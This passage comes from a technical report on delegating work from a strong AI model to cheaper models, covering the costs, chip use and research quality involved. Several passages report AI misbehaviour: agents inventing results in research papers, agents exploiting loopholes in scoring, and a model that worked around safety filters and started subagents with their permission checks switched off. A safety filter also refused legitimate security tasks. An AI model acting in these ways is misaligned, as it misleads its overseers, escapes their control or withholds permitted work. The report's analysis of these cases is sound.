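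Token counts that ignore caching can overstate how much of an agent's work is reading. *CacheWise* (2026) found that coding agents have about 21 times as many input tokens per output token as chatbots do, if the chips reprocess the whole conversation on every call. Yuan and colleagues found that, with caching, agents added an average of only 1.5 to 7.3 new input tokens for each token they wrote.

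Cached input is cheap, but the chips still read through it for every new token, as *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026) explains. *Observation, Not Prediction* (2026) found that reading the cache from memory, not calculation, limits how fast chips write output for agents with long conversations. Epoch AI estimated that all of Nvidia's latest chips together could write 20 billion tokens per second with 8,000-token prompts but only 500 million with 128,000-token prompts. This fortyfold gap overstates the slowdown for agents because Epoch AI assumed that the chips process each prompt from scratch. Part of the gap would remain even with a perfect cache.

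Delegation changes the mixture of tokens, so the total price of the strong model's tokens and its chip time can fall by different amounts. Suppose the strong model makes 26% as many calls as before, as Sol did on DeepSWE, but writes 60% as much text (an invented figure) because it still writes all the code. By the shares in the table, the price falls to about 31% of the original, close to the 33% that Gu and Lin measured. If output takes 95% of the chip time, the model's chip time falls only to 58%, and the developer would need 15 copies instead of 9.

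The average cost of Sol's calls rose from about 1.2 to 1.5 cents, which is some evidence that its remaining calls were heavier. Its conversations probably didn't get much shorter, since the text that tools returned to it shrank by only 11 to 12% on DeepSWE.

The number of copies of the strong model could instead fall by more than the price does when a cheap model writes long stretches of code from a short plan. The strong model then generates fewer output tokens, which take up the most chip time.

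A provider's profit margin distorts a developer's comparison of costs before and after delegation only if it differs between types of token, because a uniform margin cancels out. vLLM priced the tokens its three test models processed at the rates for Anthropic's Opus 5 and got 15 to 106 times the cost of running the hardware. Those models were not Opus 5, so this range is only weak evidence of Anthropic's own margin.

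A developer with its own chips can avoid the problem by replaying the same tasks with and without weaker models as workers, and finding the smallest number of copies of the strongest model that keeps up in each case.

### Leads that wait

Such a test should run many tasks at once, because waiting conversations also take up memory. According to a figure cited in *The Workload-Router-Pool Architecture for LLM Inference Optimization* (2026), agents spend 40 to 60% of a session waiting for tools. During the wait, the serving software may delete the conversation's cache to make room for others, and the chips then have to process the whole conversation again.

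Yuan and colleagues found that this happens abruptly. With 15 agents on a server with two chips, 99% of the input came from the cache and each request produced 30 tokens per second. With 20 agents, the caches no longer fitted, the cached share fell to 17%, and each request slowed to 17 tokens per second. If all the agents had been writing at once, 20 agents would have produced less text in total than 15. In the *Beyond Benchmarks* records from the researcher's laptop, conversations with nothing in the cache waited a median of 69 seconds for the first new token, compared with 2.8 seconds for those almost fully cached.

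Delegation removes the strong subagents' conversations from this memory, but it keeps each lead's conversation open longer. Delegent tells its lead to wait for its workers' reports, and the median DeepSWE task takes 38 minutes instead of 25. To finish 1,000 such tasks per hour, a developer would have about 630 leads open at once instead of 420. If every lead's cache stayed on the chips, the strongest model might need more memory for leads than it did without delegation, even though those leads wrote less.

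Operators can move a waiting conversation's cache to ordinary memory or disk and bring it back when the report arrives, as vLLM does. There is plenty of time for this when a lead waits ten minutes for a worker to investigate a bug, but not when an agent pauses for two seconds to search a file. A developer that wants few copies should therefore have its strongest model hand over long subtasks in one go.

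## Experiments on automated research

The software experiments gave each agent a specification and tested its work against it, but research often has neither a specification nor such tests. Someone has to choose what to try, identical experiments can give different results, and a faulty experiment can produce a number that looks like a discovery. In *ScienceFlow*, Huawei's ScienceFlow Team (2026) warned that apparent progress may come from noisy measurement, and that a promising direction can use a lot of time and computing before its flaws appear.

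The noise is more misleading when there are many attempts. Suppose twenty workers each test a useless change to a training recipe, and scores from identical runs vary with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the best of the twenty will look about 1.9 points better than it is. With 140 workers, the error grows to 2.6 points. Repeating the winning run from several new random starts would expose most such errors.

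### A strong Advisor with cheap Workers

In *Stateless Language Agents*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2026) built a system for problems where answers can be scored but the best answer is unknown. One agent, the Advisor, decides which experiments to run, and several Workers carry them out. No agent keeps its conversation from one round to the next. An ordinary program, the harness, stores every candidate solution with its score and writes a new briefing each time an agent starts.

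In each round, the Advisor reads the task, the best solution so far and a summary of recent attempts, which separates ideas that failed from code that crashed. It then gives each Worker a specific experiment. Each Worker makes three attempts per round and sees only its assignment, its latest solution and the feedback on its last attempt. A program that the Workers cannot alter scores each attempt.

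The tasks were to speed up small chip programs called kernels, to build or rewrite four large pieces of software, and to solve a cryptography problem, with budgets of 200 million to a billion tokens. With GPT-5.5 in both roles, the system beat three other research systems on every task. On the main kernel problem, it averaged 1,112 processor cycles over three runs (fewer is better), with a standard deviation of 9. The best of the other systems averaged 1,276, with a standard deviation of 134.

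The Advisor's choices contributed to this. When Zhang and colleagues resumed saved runs without the Advisor's assignments, the runs made 11 to 84% less progress. Yet the Advisor used at most 0.51% of the tokens and 2.3% of the cost. It also starts each round in a new conversation, so unlike a lead that waits for its workers, it doesn't occupy chip memory while the Workers are busy.

In a further comparison, Zhang and colleagues gave a GPT-5.5 Advisor three Workers running either GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.4 mini, which costs 15% as much per token. After $100 of model calls, the mini Workers scored 20.88 on rewriting the version-control program Git in the language Zig, and the GPT-5.5 Workers scored 19.68. On kernel optimisation, the GPT-5.5 Workers did better for the same money.

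The 1.2-point lead in the Git comparison is weak evidence because it comes from one run of each kind. Zhang and colleagues repeated only the kernel runs with GPT-5.5 and the tests from saved states. On another of the software tasks, runs that continued from the same saved state for 100 million more tokens had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.9 points, and complete runs probably vary more. On a third, the score was 14.8 with 1 Worker, 45.2 with 3, 18.1 with 7 and 38.1 with 15, and team size is unlikely to explain such swings.

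The $100 mark also comes early in a long run. Based on the token mix recorded on another software task, $100 buys about 80 million tokens with GPT-5.5 Workers, a ninth of their full token budget, and about 460 million with mini Workers. Early rankings often reversed in this study. The system trailed its strongest rival on all four software tasks at a quarter of the budget but led on all four at the end. The GPT-5.5 team reached 28.84 on the Git task with its full budget, and mini Workers might never reach that score.

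For a developer protecting its strongest model, the Advisor's share of the work matters more than those 1.2 points. If the Advisor takes the same share of tokens with either kind of Worker, it would account for roughly $13 of the $100 spent with mini Workers. GPT-5.5 would then do about 13% of the work it does when it fills both roles, and the 25 research copies in the earlier example would fall to 4. The strongest model's share is much smaller here than the 33% that Sol kept on DeepSWE, mainly because these Workers write all the code.

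### More attempts or better attempts

The earlier formula for the chance of losing at least one copy of the weights, 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, also gives the chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts that each succeed with probability *p*. One GPT-5.5 attempt costs as much as almost seven GPT-5.4 mini attempts of the same length. If GPT-5.5 succeeds 20% of the time, mini needs to succeed only about 3% of the time to do as well for the same money. This assumes that a program can cheaply recognise the successful attempt and that mini can succeed at all. On the kernel task, checking was cheap but the stronger Workers still did better, probably because the remaining improvements were too hard for mini to find often enough.

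The cost of running experiments reduces the advantage of cheaper models. Suppose a GPT-5.5 attempt uses $3 of tokens, a mini attempt uses 45 cents, and each needs a $20 training run. The same money then buys only 12% more mini attempts, and mini would have to succeed 18% of the time to break even. Zhang and colleagues left out the cost of running experiments, so their comparison favours cheap Workers more than one based on large training runs would.

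The *TasteVal* benchmark (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how much compute good research choices save. The model under test acts as the Researcher, describing experiments and interpreting the results. A Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code and runs it on a single Nvidia H100 chip for up to 40 hours. The Researcher never sees the code. Each model made six attempts at each of eight AI research tasks, such as choosing training data. At least two human experts also attempted each task with the same Coder, and the best of them set the baseline.

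The result is a compute multiplier, the computing time the expert needs to reach a given score divided by the time the model needs. GPT-4 had a multiplier of 0.03, Opus 4.8 had 0.84 and Opus 5.5 had 2.30. By these figures, a team led by Opus 4.8 needs 2.7 times as much experimental computing as the same team led by Opus 5.5. These estimates are very uncertain (the 95% interval for Opus 5.5 is 1.15 to 4.37), but Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the trend. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

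Keeping the Researcher away from the code did not measurably reduce performance. The multiplier was 0.84 with the work divided and 0.80 when Opus 4.8 did both jobs itself, a difference that was not statistically significant. The divided version cost about $190 per run, compared with $101 for the single agent. The performance result is encouraging for a lead model inside a weight enclave, which would also work without direct access to the code.

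More thinking by the Researcher also saved computing on experiments. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep thinking while experiments ran, it was 1.38 times as efficient, although the interval (0.86 to 2.18) is consistent with no gain, and total cost rose 53%. A developer short of chips for experiments would therefore have a reason to give the strongest model more work, which would raise the number of copies again.

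In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) tested the quality of models' research proposals. Six models each read seven recent papers on language models and proposed five small experiments per paper. Each model did this once as a single researcher and once as a team of instances that drafted, criticised and revised the proposals. Opus 5.5 or Sol then ran every experiment, so that a weak model's coding could not affect how its ideas were tested. Three AI auditors judged the results. The table compares Sol with Luna.

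| Proposer | Cost per five experiments | Sound, valuable and new, of five | The same, per $100 | Beyond the paper and not obvious, of 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sol alone | $10.00 | 3.00 | 30 | 20 |
| Sol team | $13.20 | 3.71 | 28 | 22 |
| Luna alone | $9.10 | 0.71 | 8 | 6 |
| Luna team | $8.10 | 2.00 | 25 | 7 |

The Luna team produced almost as many worthwhile experiments per dollar as the Sol team, but far fewer that went beyond the obvious. Replacing Sol with Luna saved little money, because most of the cost came from running the experiments. Kanke ran each set-up only once per paper, and AI models made all the judgements, so small differences in the table mean little.

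### Which role needs the stronger model

Jiang and colleagues, whose pairings of planners and executors gave mixed results on software, also tested their benchmark, AgentCARD, on four other kinds of work. They measured how much a team gains from a stronger model in each role. With a weak and a strong candidate for each role there are four possible teams, and the gain from a stronger planner is its average effect over both executors:

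gain from a stronger planner = ½(*A*ₛᵥᵥ − *A*ᵥᵥᵥᵥ) + ½(*A*ₛₛ − *A*ᵥᵥₛ)

One experiment paired a planner model with an executor model, each either weak or strong, and measured the percentage of tasks each pair solved. On questions about financial documents, the weak pair solved 28.7%. A stronger planner alone lowered this to 20.0%, a stronger executor alone raised it to 60.0%, and the strong pair solved 57.3%. Averaged over the weak and strong versions of the other model, a stronger planner lowered the score by 5.7 points and a stronger executor raised it by 34.3 points.

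On two other tasks, a stronger planner helped more than a stronger executor. On requests to a medical records system, the stronger planner added 29 points and the stronger executor 3. On software fixes with small open models, the planner added 20 points and the executor nothing. The executor mattered more on mathematics problems that agents solve with Python, where it added 28 points. These problems are probably the closest of the five tasks to research.

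The upgrade in that last result was from a model with 4 billion parameters to one with 27 billion, so it doesn't show that the executor must be the strongest model. With Opus 4.6 as the planner, the 27-billion-parameter executor solved 80.6% of the mathematics problems at a twelfth of the cost of using Opus in both roles. An executor needs enough skill to carry out the plan, but more skill may add little.

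The strongest model can also check plans instead of writing them. On a test of general tool use, a team in which GLM-5.1 planned for a cheap executor solved 69.9% of tasks. When GPT-5.4 reviewed the plans and sent back those with defects, the team solved 83.8%. This was better than the 80.4% it solved with GPT-5.4 as the planner, and it cost less. When GLM-5.1 reviewed GPT-5.4's plans, the team solved only 75.3%. Jiang and colleagues concluded that a reviewer helps only if it is a better planner than the model whose plans it reviews.

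*CLEAR* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) applied the planner-and-coder design to machine learning. Opus 4.6 turned a research paper into a specification, divided the work into parts and joined the finished code. Several instances of Sonnet 4.6, a cheaper model, wrote the parts in parallel and fixed failures. On PaperBench, where agents must reproduce 20 machine-learning papers without the original code, the two models together scored 29.87 out of 100 at $7.91 per paper. The best rival system, running on the Chinese model GLM-5, scored 33.73 at $12.20.

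Liu and colleagues did not test Opus in both roles, so these scores don't show how much quality is lost by using cheaper coders. They did test the same two models without the procedure for writing specifications, and that setup scored 24.14 and cost $10.08 per paper. Having Opus write precise specifications seems to have made up for its cost by reducing confusion later.

### Errors that a reviewer misses

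Some checks need almost no work from the strongest model, because a program can run a test, count a kernel's cycles or repeat a calculation on another machine. Kanke's study deleted the results that came with each experiment and reran the evaluation on a fresh machine, which would catch an invented number. But the rerun used the same code, so it would repeat any error in the evaluation.

*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari et al., 2026) tested whether AI models can spot a flawed experiment design before anyone runs the experiment. Each test pair consisted of an experiment from a published machine-learning paper and a copy with one planted flaw, which typically changed about 2% of the text. In about a fifth of the 1,858 pairs, the flaw was that the copy changed something else along with the method under test. In the learning-rate example, this would be like also training the new recipe for longer.

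To pass a pair, a model had to pick the sound design over the flawed one in both orders of presentation, which guessing would achieve 25% of the time. Opus 5 passed 77.9% of pairs and Opus 4.6 passed 43%. The models often preferred the flawed design because it looked more specific or followed common practice. Ebadian and colleagues had removed the easiest pairs and estimate that 14% of the rest were invalid, so the scores may understate the models' skill. But a real reviewer sees only one design, without a sound version for comparison. The gap between the two models is a reason to have the strongest model review designs.

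Agents also make errors when they write up their results. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), nine leading agents each wrote 15 follow-up papers on open scientific problems set by researchers at US national laboratories. Of the 135 papers, 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent never did or gave numbers that contradicted its records. These were strong agents working without weaker helpers, and there is little reason to expect weaker ones to report more carefully.

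*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) examined 256 numbers from 18 of those papers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from the wrong run, experiment or measure. A reviewer who only checks that a number appears somewhere in the files would accept 87 to 95% of these. A program that also compared the surrounding text with the source approved 85 numbers, 78 of them correctly, but it could approve only about a quarter of all the numbers. An AI reviewer recognised more of the genuine numbers than the program did, but also accepted about three times as many misattributed ones.

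Adding reviewers does not guarantee that one of them will notice a problem. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a research report that three AI auditors checked. All three missed that it no longer included a warning about a flaw in the evaluation. The agent had used the same data to choose its model and to measure final performance. Working notes can reveal more than a finished report. *Infinity Machine* (2026) reports four cases where agents exploited a loophole in the scoring. In two of them, the agents had described the exploit in their notes or messages before the human operator found it.

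Models are also careless about noise. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the best human experts used their first experiment to measure how much identical runs varied, and later ignored any single-run gain smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new random seed. A developer could have the program that runs the experiments require repeats, whichever model is in charge.

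Reviewing finished experiments does not show which experiments were never proposed. In Kanke's study, Luna's experiments were sound as often as Sol's, but their results settled the question about half as often (38% against 74%). A check for correct execution would have missed this difference. Stronger models have blind spots too, since on one paper all four larger models wrote the same test first, whether they worked alone or in teams. Jaffe and Sherburn labelled 540 submissions and about 1,600 other experiments, and found no component that was new to the literature. The human experts produced none either, so the tasks may not have required invention.

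### Small experiments with clean scores

None of these experiments ran at the scale of a developer's own research. *TasteVal* used one chip at a time, and Kanke limited each experiment to 45 minutes on one chip, with models of up to 8 billion parameters. A developer's experiments can occupy thousands of chips, which makes each wasted attempt far more expensive. A single long run in Zhang and colleagues' study cost hundreds to thousands of dollars in model calls, so they repeated few runs.

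Most of the tasks also had a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Opus 5.0 and from 0.14 to 0.06 for the older Opus 4.5. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents worked on two open-ended projects without a clear score. They did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but one expert reviewer called a conclusion drawn from limited tests "a huge leap".

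In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn varied the Researcher and kept the Coder fixed. The same setup could supply a test that is still missing, in which the strongest model stays the Researcher and progressively cheaper models replace the Coder. This would show how much experimental computing a weaker workforce wastes on AI research tasks.

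## What developers and users already do

Companies already sell systems that mix strong and weak models, and some users have built their own, nearly all of them to save money. In Anthropic's largest showcase projects, where money mattered less, every agent ran on the same strong model.

### A cheap model that asks for advice

Anthropic's adviser tool, released in April 2026, lets Sonnet or Haiku run a task and call Opus for advice. Opus receives the relevant context and returns a plan, a correction or a signal to stop. It never uses tools or writes to the user. The customer can cap consultations per request, and Anthropic's sample code sets the cap at three. A developer that wanted to limit copies of its strongest model could use the same setting to limit how often each task consults it.

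Anthropic published results from three tests. On 300 programming problems in nine languages, averaged over five trials, Sonnet 4.6 with Opus 4.6 as its adviser scored 2.7 points higher than Sonnet alone and cost 11.9% less per task. On 89 command-line tasks, with five attempts at each, the pair also scored higher than Sonnet alone and cost less. On BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that need difficult web searches, Haiku 4.5 scored 19.7% alone and 41.2% with Opus advising.

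Surprisingly, the programming tasks cost less when Sonnet consulted a more expensive model. Good advice may have helped it avoid some approaches that didn't work. But Sonnet's thinking mode was on when it worked alone and off when it had an adviser, which may explain part of the saving.

Anthropic describes the pair as close to Opus in ability, but it gave no score for Opus alone and recommended that customers run that comparison themselves. One reason to doubt the claim is the Haiku result. Even with occasional advice from Opus, which is stronger than Sonnet, Haiku scored 29% lower on BrowseComp than Sonnet did alone.

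### Cursor's planners and workers

Cursor, which sells a code editor with built-in AI agents, uses the opposite arrangement, with the strong model in charge. Cursor's Wilson Lin describes the system in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*. Planner agents, which never write code, split a goal into pieces and assign each piece to a worker agent, which does no planning. Lin thinks the main benefit is that neither kind of agent has to keep both the whole project and the details in its context.

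Cursor tested the system by having it rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, in the programming language Rust. The agents had the 835-page manual but no source code, tests, working copy of SQLite or internet access. Cursor graded the results on millions of database queries with known answers and did not tell the agents about this test.

The costs below come from The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*. Composer 2.5 is Cursor's own cheap model.

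| Models | Total cost | Final test result |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 planning, Composer 2.5 working | $1,339 | 100% |
| Grok 4.5 in both roles | $1,928 | 100% |
| Fable 5 planning, Composer 2.5 working | $2,234 | 100% |
| Opus 4.8 on its own | $5,153 | graded only informally |
| GPT-5.5 in both roles | $10,565 | 100% |
| Fable 5 on its own | $20,057 | graded only informally |

After four hours, the four graded teams had passed between 73% and 85% of the test, and all of them later passed everything. Because every team eventually passed, the final scores can't be used to tell whether the cheaper workers wrote worse code. To measure that, Cursor would have had to grade a team with Opus in both roles under the same conditions. Its results do show that a strong planner with cheaper workers can finish a large job.

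The costs also show roughly how little of the work the strong model did. In the cheapest team, the Composer workers cost $411, so Opus's planning cost about $930, or 18% of what Opus cost on its own. Lin reports that Fable 5's planning cost slightly less than Opus's, which makes it less than 5% of what Fable 5 cost on its own. At those rates, the 25 research copies in the earlier example would fall to five with Opus or two with Fable 5. These percentages are uncertain, because Lin draws no conclusions about the quality of the two solo runs and does not say whether they were single agents or teams with one model in both roles. They are also shares of price, which can differ a good deal from shares of chip time.

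In the two Composer teams, Fable 5 used far fewer planning tokens than Opus, but its workers used several times as many tokens as Opus's workers and cost at least $1,300. Perhaps the shorter plans left the workers more to figure out. A developer trying to save copies of its strongest model might welcome that trade, but each team ran only once, which is too little evidence to plan around.

According to The Decoder, Composer 2.5 performs about as well on benchmarks as Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and costs $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about workers much weaker than their planner. Cursor also has a commercial interest in the result because it sells Composer. It built Composer on Kimi K2.5, an open model. That would reassure a developer worried about theft, because it means a company can get a capable worker without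 distilling its own strongest model.

How the agents were organised seems to have mattered at least as much as the choice of models. When Cursor ran the same models in an older version of its system, the teams had passed between 11% and 77% of the test after four hours. With Grok 4.5, the old system saved 68,000 code changes in two hours and had more than 70,000 conflicts between agents editing the same files. The new system had fewer than a thousand conflicts in four hours. For the new system, Cursor had told planners to settle design questions themselves and write down their decisions, and had given a neutral agent the job of resolving conflicts.

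A new strong model may not work well in such a system right away. Lin wanted to use GPT-5.6 Sol, but it went into runaway loops that the other models had not produced, and there was no time to rewrite the prompts, so Cursor used GPT-5.5 instead. A developer that always wants its newest model as the lead may have to rewrite its prompts with each release.

### Users who did better with one strong model

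AkitaOnRails' *LLM Benchmarks*, an independent developer's account from April 2026, concludes that mixing models is usually a waste of effort. The developer had every set-up build a chat application with the Rails web framework and scored each result out of 100. Opus 4.7 alone scored 97 in 18 minutes, for about $4.

In the first round, the main model could hand work to a helper in seven set-ups, and the prompts urged it to, but it never did. Gu and Lin later saw Sol delegate without being told to on nearly every long programming task, so the length of the job may matter. In the second round, the developer forbade the main model to write code, and seven pairings scored between 90 and 95. In the third, Opus directed workers that ran in a separate program. Opus with Kimi K2.6 scored 97, the same as Opus alone, and Opus with Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 94. Opus with DeepSeek V4 Pro failed because of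 a software incompatibility.

Opus's plans clearly helped the weaker models. On their own, Kimi K2.6 scored 87, Qwen 3.6 Plus 71 and GLM 5.1 46, but GLM scored 93 when Opus planned for it in the second round. The planning took a lot of Opus's time, however. The developer estimated that planning for Kimi cost about $5 in Opus usage, more than it cost to have Opus do the whole job alone, and the task took 30 to 40 minutes. A team like that would need more copies of the strong model than a single agent would.

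The evidence is limited to one small application and apparently one run of each pairing. The cost figures are also rough, since the developer lists the same solo run at $1.10 in one place and $4.04 in another. AkitaOnRails acknowledges that the conclusion could reverse for large batches of independent jobs, such as making the same change to 50 files, where many workers can follow one plan.

The software company Quesma published a larger test in August 2026. It built a team from four Claude models and ran it five times on each of the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. Fable 5 planned and delegated, Opus 5 did the work, Sonnet 5 checked it and Haiku 4.5 scouted. The team solved 78% of the tasks, which put it seventh on the public leaderboard, and cost $1,178 to run. The top entry, a single model, solved 83.8% at about half the cost.

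Three security tasks, such as recovering a password, failed every time because a safety filter refused them, though Opus 5 solved all three when Quesma asked it directly. Quesma could not explain the difference but suspects that a short order from another agent, without context, looks more suspicious than a request from a person. The team would have come third if those tasks had counted as solved. A developer could adjust the filter for its own staff, but it would first have to notice that its worker models were refusing legitimate research.

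The team solved 91% of tasks when the lead called its checker and 43% when it didn't. Part of that gap arises because, as Quesma admits, the lead called the checker mainly when the work seemed finished. Runs with three to five hand-offs succeeded 90% of the time, while those with six or more succeeded half the time and cost nearly four times as much. Too much delegation may have caused the failures, but the lead may also have delegated more because the task was going badly.

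Neither trial compared its mixed team with an equivalent team made up entirely of the strongest model. AkitaOnRails compared teams with a single agent, and Quesma compared its team with leaderboard entries that other people had set up differently. Both results therefore combine the effect of using a team with the effect of using weaker models in it.

Teams of agents may not be worth their cost even when none of the members is a weak model. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compared single agents with teams led by GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 on building web applications, at two levels of reasoning effort. The teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much, and only one of the four differences in score was statistically significant. Giving a single agent more reasoning effort was an alternative to adding more agents.

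Anthropic now gives many of its customers similar advice. According to its *Building agents* (2026), a single agent that loads instructions as needed frequently beat designs with subagents in several companies' systems, often at lower cost and with less delay. One company found that a dozen specialist subagents made its customer-facing agent slower and its tone inconsistent. These were mostly business systems, which differ greatly from AI research. Anthropic still recommends subagents for tasks that can run in parallel, for verification, and when a single conversation grows so long that quality drops, and it says they have a place at the research frontier.

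### Projects that used one strong model throughout

Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents rewrote Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Anthropic reports that this took 11 days and about 6 billion output tokens, all from one internal research model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. The agents also checked each other's work. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, these checks caught several false statements before anyone tried to prove them.

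Anthropic repeated the project with a much larger team. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes one lead and 999 helpers, all running on an early version of Fable 5.2. The lead split up the work, and the agents claimed tasks and shared notes through a common database. They finished in 28.7 hours with a third as many output tokens as the first run. The two runs are not a clean comparison of models or team sizes, because the second team also received a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 smaller results from the first proof.

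Cheaper models should have been attractive here because Lean automatically rejects any faulty proof, so their mistakes would have wasted time without spoiling the result. At Fable 5.2's public price of $40 per million output tokens, the second run's output alone would cost a customer about $80,000. The same number of tokens at Composer's price would cost $5,000, though a weaker model might need many more tokens or never manage the harder steps.

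Anthropic used its best available model for every role anyway. Martin, whose account came out on the day Anthropic launched Fable 5.2, calls the run a toy experiment in what teams of such models can do. Using a weaker model for 999 of the agents would have defeated that purpose, so the choice is limited evidence of how Anthropic runs its ordinary research, or of whether a developer in a hurry, with its own chips, would bother with weaker workers.

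Other large projects followed the same pattern. The Decoder reports that 64 instances of a prerelease Fable 5 did most of the work of rewriting Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, in a different language. The job took 11 days, cost about $165,000 and produced over a million lines of code. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an earlier project in which 16 Claude agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler for about $20,000. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents ran on an unreleased model.

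#### How many copies a thousand agents need

Replacing the 999 Fermat helpers with a weaker model would have saved very few copies. A third of 6 billion tokens in 28.7 hours is about 19,000 tokens per second, which one loaded copy could supply at the 20,000 tokens per second assumed earlier. Even if a model of Fable 5.2's size ran at half that rate, the whole team would need only two copies for writing, plus a few for reading prompts. The agents' 1,000 separate machines held no weights and sent their requests to the model through a gateway. OpenAI's run wrote about 21 times as much text per second. Delegation starts to save many copies at that scale, or when many projects run at once.

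A developer can also save tokens by letting the strongest model think less when it acts as a worker. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* recommends the model's lowest effort setting for fast subagents, and reports that it scored close to Fable 5.1 at higher settings. This approach produced the clearest saving in the AkitaOnRails trials. GPT-5.4 at its highest effort, directing GPT-5.4 at medium effort, scored 94 and cost $1 to $3, compared with about $16 for GPT-5.4 alone. The approach needs fewer copies of the strongest model and adds no second model to guard, but every worker still runs on the protected weights, so all of the workers' commands and code have to leave the weight enclave.

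### What staff use, and whether anyone rations it

Public accounts suggest that staff at AI labs use the strongest model as soon as they can. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that before their release, the two models helped its engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. Willison (2026), in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, reports that 65% of the team's product code changes now come from Claude Tag, an agent that works in Slack. That figure doesn't show which Claude model wrote the changes.

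Anthropic also monitors the models its staff use. In the safety report it published with Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, Anthropic said the model had in rare cases worked around safety filters, and in very rare cases had started subagents with their permission checks switched off. Such behaviour appeared in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. It still matters when a strong model leads many workers, because the lead must not be able to change the workers' permissions.

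The published limits on access apply to outsiders. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Anyone can use Fable, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. These limits control what customers can do with the model, not how many copies Anthropic loads. Now that Fable is on general sale, rationing the model among Anthropic's researchers would barely reduce the exposure of its weights. Rationing would have helped more before the launch, when only staff and testers were using the model.

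No leading developer appears to have published a quota on how much its staff may use its strongest model. The closest policy is Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for capabilities research, but this doesn't limit the number of copies afterwards. Developers may well ration use privately because chips are scarce, but outsiders probably wouldn't know, since companies rarely explain how they divide chips between teams.

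## Models of how much research speed would be lost

The experiments and commercial systems described so far show how well mixed teams do particular jobs. A developer also needs to know how a weaker workforce would affect the pace of its whole research programme. Nobody seems to have measured this, so estimates usually come from economic models that treat research as a combination of labour and computing.

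### The labour-and-compute model

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, set out one such model in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. He wrote it to question Anthropic's poll in which staff reported a fourfold gain. In the model,

software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

Software progress means better training methods and model designs, which get more capability from the same chips. Experiment compute is the chips used to test new ideas. It is a large expense because companies run experiments at many scales and train models they never release before starting the final training run, as Denain and Wu of Epoch AI explain.

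Greenblatt measures labour by speed. If AI helps a company's staff as much as doing everything four times faster would, including meetings and thinking, labour has risen fourfold.

Doubling both inputs doubles progress. Doubling labour alone raises it by only 46%, because the extra ideas have to share the same chips.

The exponents are guesses. Greenblatt tends to think they are 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for research computing, but he finds 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible in either order, and he trusts the formula only for changes of less than about thirtyfold. Tadepalli (2026) uses the same numbers in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* and offers a partial check on them. Under this kind of formula, a company that divides its budget well spends on each input in proportion to that input's exponent. Epoch AI estimates that AI companies spend less on staff than on research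 computing, so the exponent on labour is more likely to be below 0.55 than above it.

The table shows how fast software would progress, as a percentage of its original pace, if weaker workers reduced effective labour. The last column shows how large a loss of labour 10% more experiment compute would offset.

| Exponents (labour, compute) | Labour halved | Labour cut by a fifth | Loss cancelled by 10% more compute |
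|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.3 | 62% | 86% | 4% |
| 0.55, 0.45 | 68% | 88% | 7.5% |
| 0.3, 0.7 | 81% | 94% | 20% |

Under Greenblatt's preferred exponents, a year's worth of software progress takes almost 18 months with half the labour, and about 13 and a half months with a fifth less labour.

The last column matters because weaker models use fewer chips, which leaves more for experiments. In the AI 2027 forecast, a leading company uses 6% of its compute to run research agents. Suppose experiments take 30% (an invented figure) and delegation frees half of the agents' chips, after subtracting those the weaker models need. Experiment compute then rises by 10%, which makes up for a 7.5% loss of labour. To make up for halved labour, the developer would need 2.3 times as much experiment compute, which is more than delegation can free.

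Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to software and the rest to larger training runs. A weaker research workforce wouldn't directly shrink the training runs, so halving labour would slow overall progress to 79% of its former pace. At a company where AI had already multiplied labour by four, progress would slow to 74% of its former pace, because software would account for more of it there.

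The formula itself may also be wrong. It belongs to a family called Cobb-Douglas, in which more of one input can always make up for less of the other. In many members of another family, called CES, the scarcer input increasingly sets the pace. One example with the same weights is

progress = 1 ÷ (0.55 ÷ labour + 0.45 ÷ compute)

Suppose AI has multiplied labour by ten while compute has stayed the same. Halving labour would then slow progress by only 10%, because compute is the main constraint, compared with 35% if AI had not multiplied labour at all. Greenblatt thinks a Cobb-Douglas model is closer to the truth, but a developer whose agents spend much of their time waiting for compute would probably lose less than the first table suggests.

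### Estimating the loss of labour

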